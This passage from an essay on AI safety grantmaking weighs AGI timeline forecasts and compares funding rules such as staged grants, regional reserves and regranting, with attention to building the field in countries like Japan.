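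The panel's recent record is a reason to doubt its later dates. Its median expert expected AI to complete 3.4-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, as measured by METR. Claude Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours on that measure before the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts of the last 18 months and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most, while AI company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

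Yet the tests behind the short forecasts may overstate AI's abilities. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's work. AI succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after Naam raised OpenAI's figure to account for ambiguous requests. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

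A funder can check whether a grant is still worth making without settling this argument. *Timelines to what?* (tlevin, 2026) does this for a two-year master's degree that makes someone 40% more effective afterwards. If very powerful AI arrives exactly seven years after enrolment, the degree makes no difference, because five years of work at 1.4 times the effectiveness equals seven years of work without the degree. tlevin then replaces the single date with the periods in which the most important decisions about AI might happen. With rough weights for those periods from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, taking the degree is clearly better.

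The result reverses when tlevin adjusts for how much good a person can do in each period. He argues that a person can do more if the decisions come early, because fewer others will be working on the problem and it will be clearer which companies and officials matter. So he triples the weight on the years before 2029 and divides the weight on the years after 2036 by three. He took these multipliers from an internal survey on a slightly different question, and says they may be "totally wrong".

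A course in a new country is the same kind of investment. Suppose $1 million of research near developers is worth 10 units if the decisions come before 2029, and 6, 3 and 1 if they come in the three later periods, because methods designed for today's models go out of date. The same money spent on the course is worth 1, 6, 10 and 12, because the course starts slowly and its graduates go on to teach others. These values are invented, as are the weights in the first and last rows of the table below, which roughly follow the short and long forecasts.

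| Weights used | Before 2029 | 2029–32 | 2033–36 | After 2036 | Research near developers | New course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short forecast | 60% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 7.6 | 4.0 |
| tlevin, with multipliers | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% | 6.5 | 5.3 |
| Greenblatt, without multipliers | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| Long forecast | 5% | 5% | 10% | 80% | 1.9 | 11.0 |

The two middle rows are based on the same view of when the decisions will come. They favour different projects only because tlevin thinks early work has more effect, so a funder's choice depends on how the effect of work changes over time as well as on when AGI will arrive.

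A funder may also have reason to plan for later dates than a researcher does. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that experienced people who can start work today should concentrate on short timelines, but that funders should focus on timelines closer to 2035. If transformative AI arrives by the end of 2027, there won't be time to hire and train enough people to spend very large sums well. The paper also rates outreach to students and a strong safety field in China as more valuable on longer timelines, when China is more likely to lead. Its numbers are rough guesses, and it says that estimating them on a different day could have changed which timeline ranked highest.

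In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney tentatively suggests planning for the 30th percentile, the date by which there is a 30% chance that powerful AI has arrived. One of his reasons is that people can switch from short-term plans to longer ones more easily than the reverse. He makes an exception for building a community, which takes years of steady work that can't be made up at the end. If a funder delays training in Japan until 2030, when it learns that timelines are long, Japan will have lost four years of training that later funding can't replace.

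In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, and equally bad if it fails when things take longer. A funder's grants should together cover both possibilities, though no single project in a new country has to. Some outreach is fast. For example, a Japanese speaker could brief officials about model testing within a month, which could matter a great deal if the Japanese government had to respond to an incident in 2027. If companies or governments slow AI development, courses that seemed too late will have time to produce results.

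### Four rules for dividing the money

Few funders will fill in the formula for every application, so they need a simpler rule. The obvious one is to fund the best projects, wherever they are. Funders then don't have to decide which countries deserve money, and if they judged projects perfectly, the next dollar would be equally valuable everywhere.

Funders judge applicants less accurately outside their own networks. A grantmaker in Berkeley can ask three friends about a Stanford student, but may know nobody who has worked with a student in Ibadan. Suppose ten excellent people apply from each place, and she recognises that eight of the Stanford applicants are excellent but only three of those from Ibadan. She could treat every application fairly by her own standards and still miss seven excellent people. She could then conclude that Nigeria has little talent, which would make her look less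 carefully there next year.

It is hard to say how often this happens, and the rejected Japanese applications don't settle it. A funder could find out by paying reviewers who know the applicants' countries to regrade fifty rejected applications from outside the hubs, then interviewing the ten best applicants. If none of the ten looks good, the funder's network isn't the problem.

Another rule is to weight grants by where companies train frontier models. It makes sense if timelines are short and the funder hopes to influence developers directly. It would send most of the money to the US and much of the rest to China, where legal limits make it hard to spend. But a funder can't infer what another dollar would achieve from where past models were trained, since the best projects near developers may already have enough money. The rule would also give nothing to a team in Warsaw with a cheap experiment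 that OpenAI could use within months.

A funder could instead reserve a share for new regions, say $1 million out of $10 million. It would then have to look for applicants it would otherwise miss, and it would learn something even from projects that fail. In a year with only $400,000 worth of good proposals, it would waste the other $600,000 unless unspent money returned to the general budget. The reserve could also end up limiting what new regions receive, because reviewers may send every Brazilian application there, including one that would have beaten Berkeley applicants for general funding. Applicants should therefore be able to compete for both the reserve and the general budget.

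Finally, the funder can make small grants in stages and decide in advance what would justify the next one. Suppose a new programme costs $600,000, has a 20% chance of doing as much good as $2.4 million spent elsewhere, and otherwise achieves nothing. Funding it all at once loses $120,000 on average. If the funder instead pays $100,000 first, and the remaining $500,000 only if the start goes well, it can stop before spending the full amount. Even if it misjudges 20% of good programmes and 20% of bad ones at that point, it gains $124,000 on average.

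But short grants may drive away the people who would have made the programme succeed. Koskinen reports that most successful research grants in Japan have covered only 6 to 12 months of expenses, and that some independent researchers have decided this is too insecure compared with a job at a company. If a short first grant put off enough good leaders to cut the chance of success from 20% to 10%, the staged version would lose $38,000 on average. A funder can avoid much of this risk by staging the expansion but not the founder's salary. For example, it could promise one organiser in Tokyo two years' pay, then decide after the first year whether to hire three more people.

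Attendance is easy to count, but it is a weak criterion because nearly every course can raise it. Better criteria for an organiser in Tokyo might be that, within 18 months, two people have started alignment jobs they would otherwise not have taken, an outside researcher has used a result from the group, and an official has asked for a second meeting. The funder should also ask how many participants went to work on making AI more capable. Setting these measures in advance stops the organiser from choosing whichever number happened to rise, and stops the funder from paying just because it likes the organiser. A long-term project could do good work and still fail these tests, so they should be fairly easy to pass at first.

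### Letting local people choose

Regranting means giving money to a local organisation, such as the non-profit that Japanese organisers want to set up, and letting it choose the final recipients. This draws on the staff's local knowledge and might also lead more people to apply. A commenter on *is the time crunch for ai safety movement building now* argues that a separately named fund would attract more applicants even if the same people judged them, much as companies sell to more customers by having several brands.

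Regranting could also make staged funding less frightening for researchers. Koskinen wants the non-profit to pay salaries in 2027 and then build a reserve that would guarantee people's jobs. An American foundation could then review the non-profit every year while a researcher in Tokyo had a two-year contract. If the money falls short of $2.1 million, Koskinen would cut two research grants first, because he thinks a mix of projects suits Japan better than concentrating the money on research.

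The idea has little independent evidence behind it. Even local staff who don't favour their friends might find it harder than a foreigner would to reject someone they will meet at next month's seminar. A funder could run a trial for less than $2.1 million by giving the non-profit $300,000 and putting an outsider with a veto on its committee. The funder could also send the same applications to its own staff without telling them what the committee chose. After two years, it would know whether the committee had picked good people whom its own staff would have turned down.
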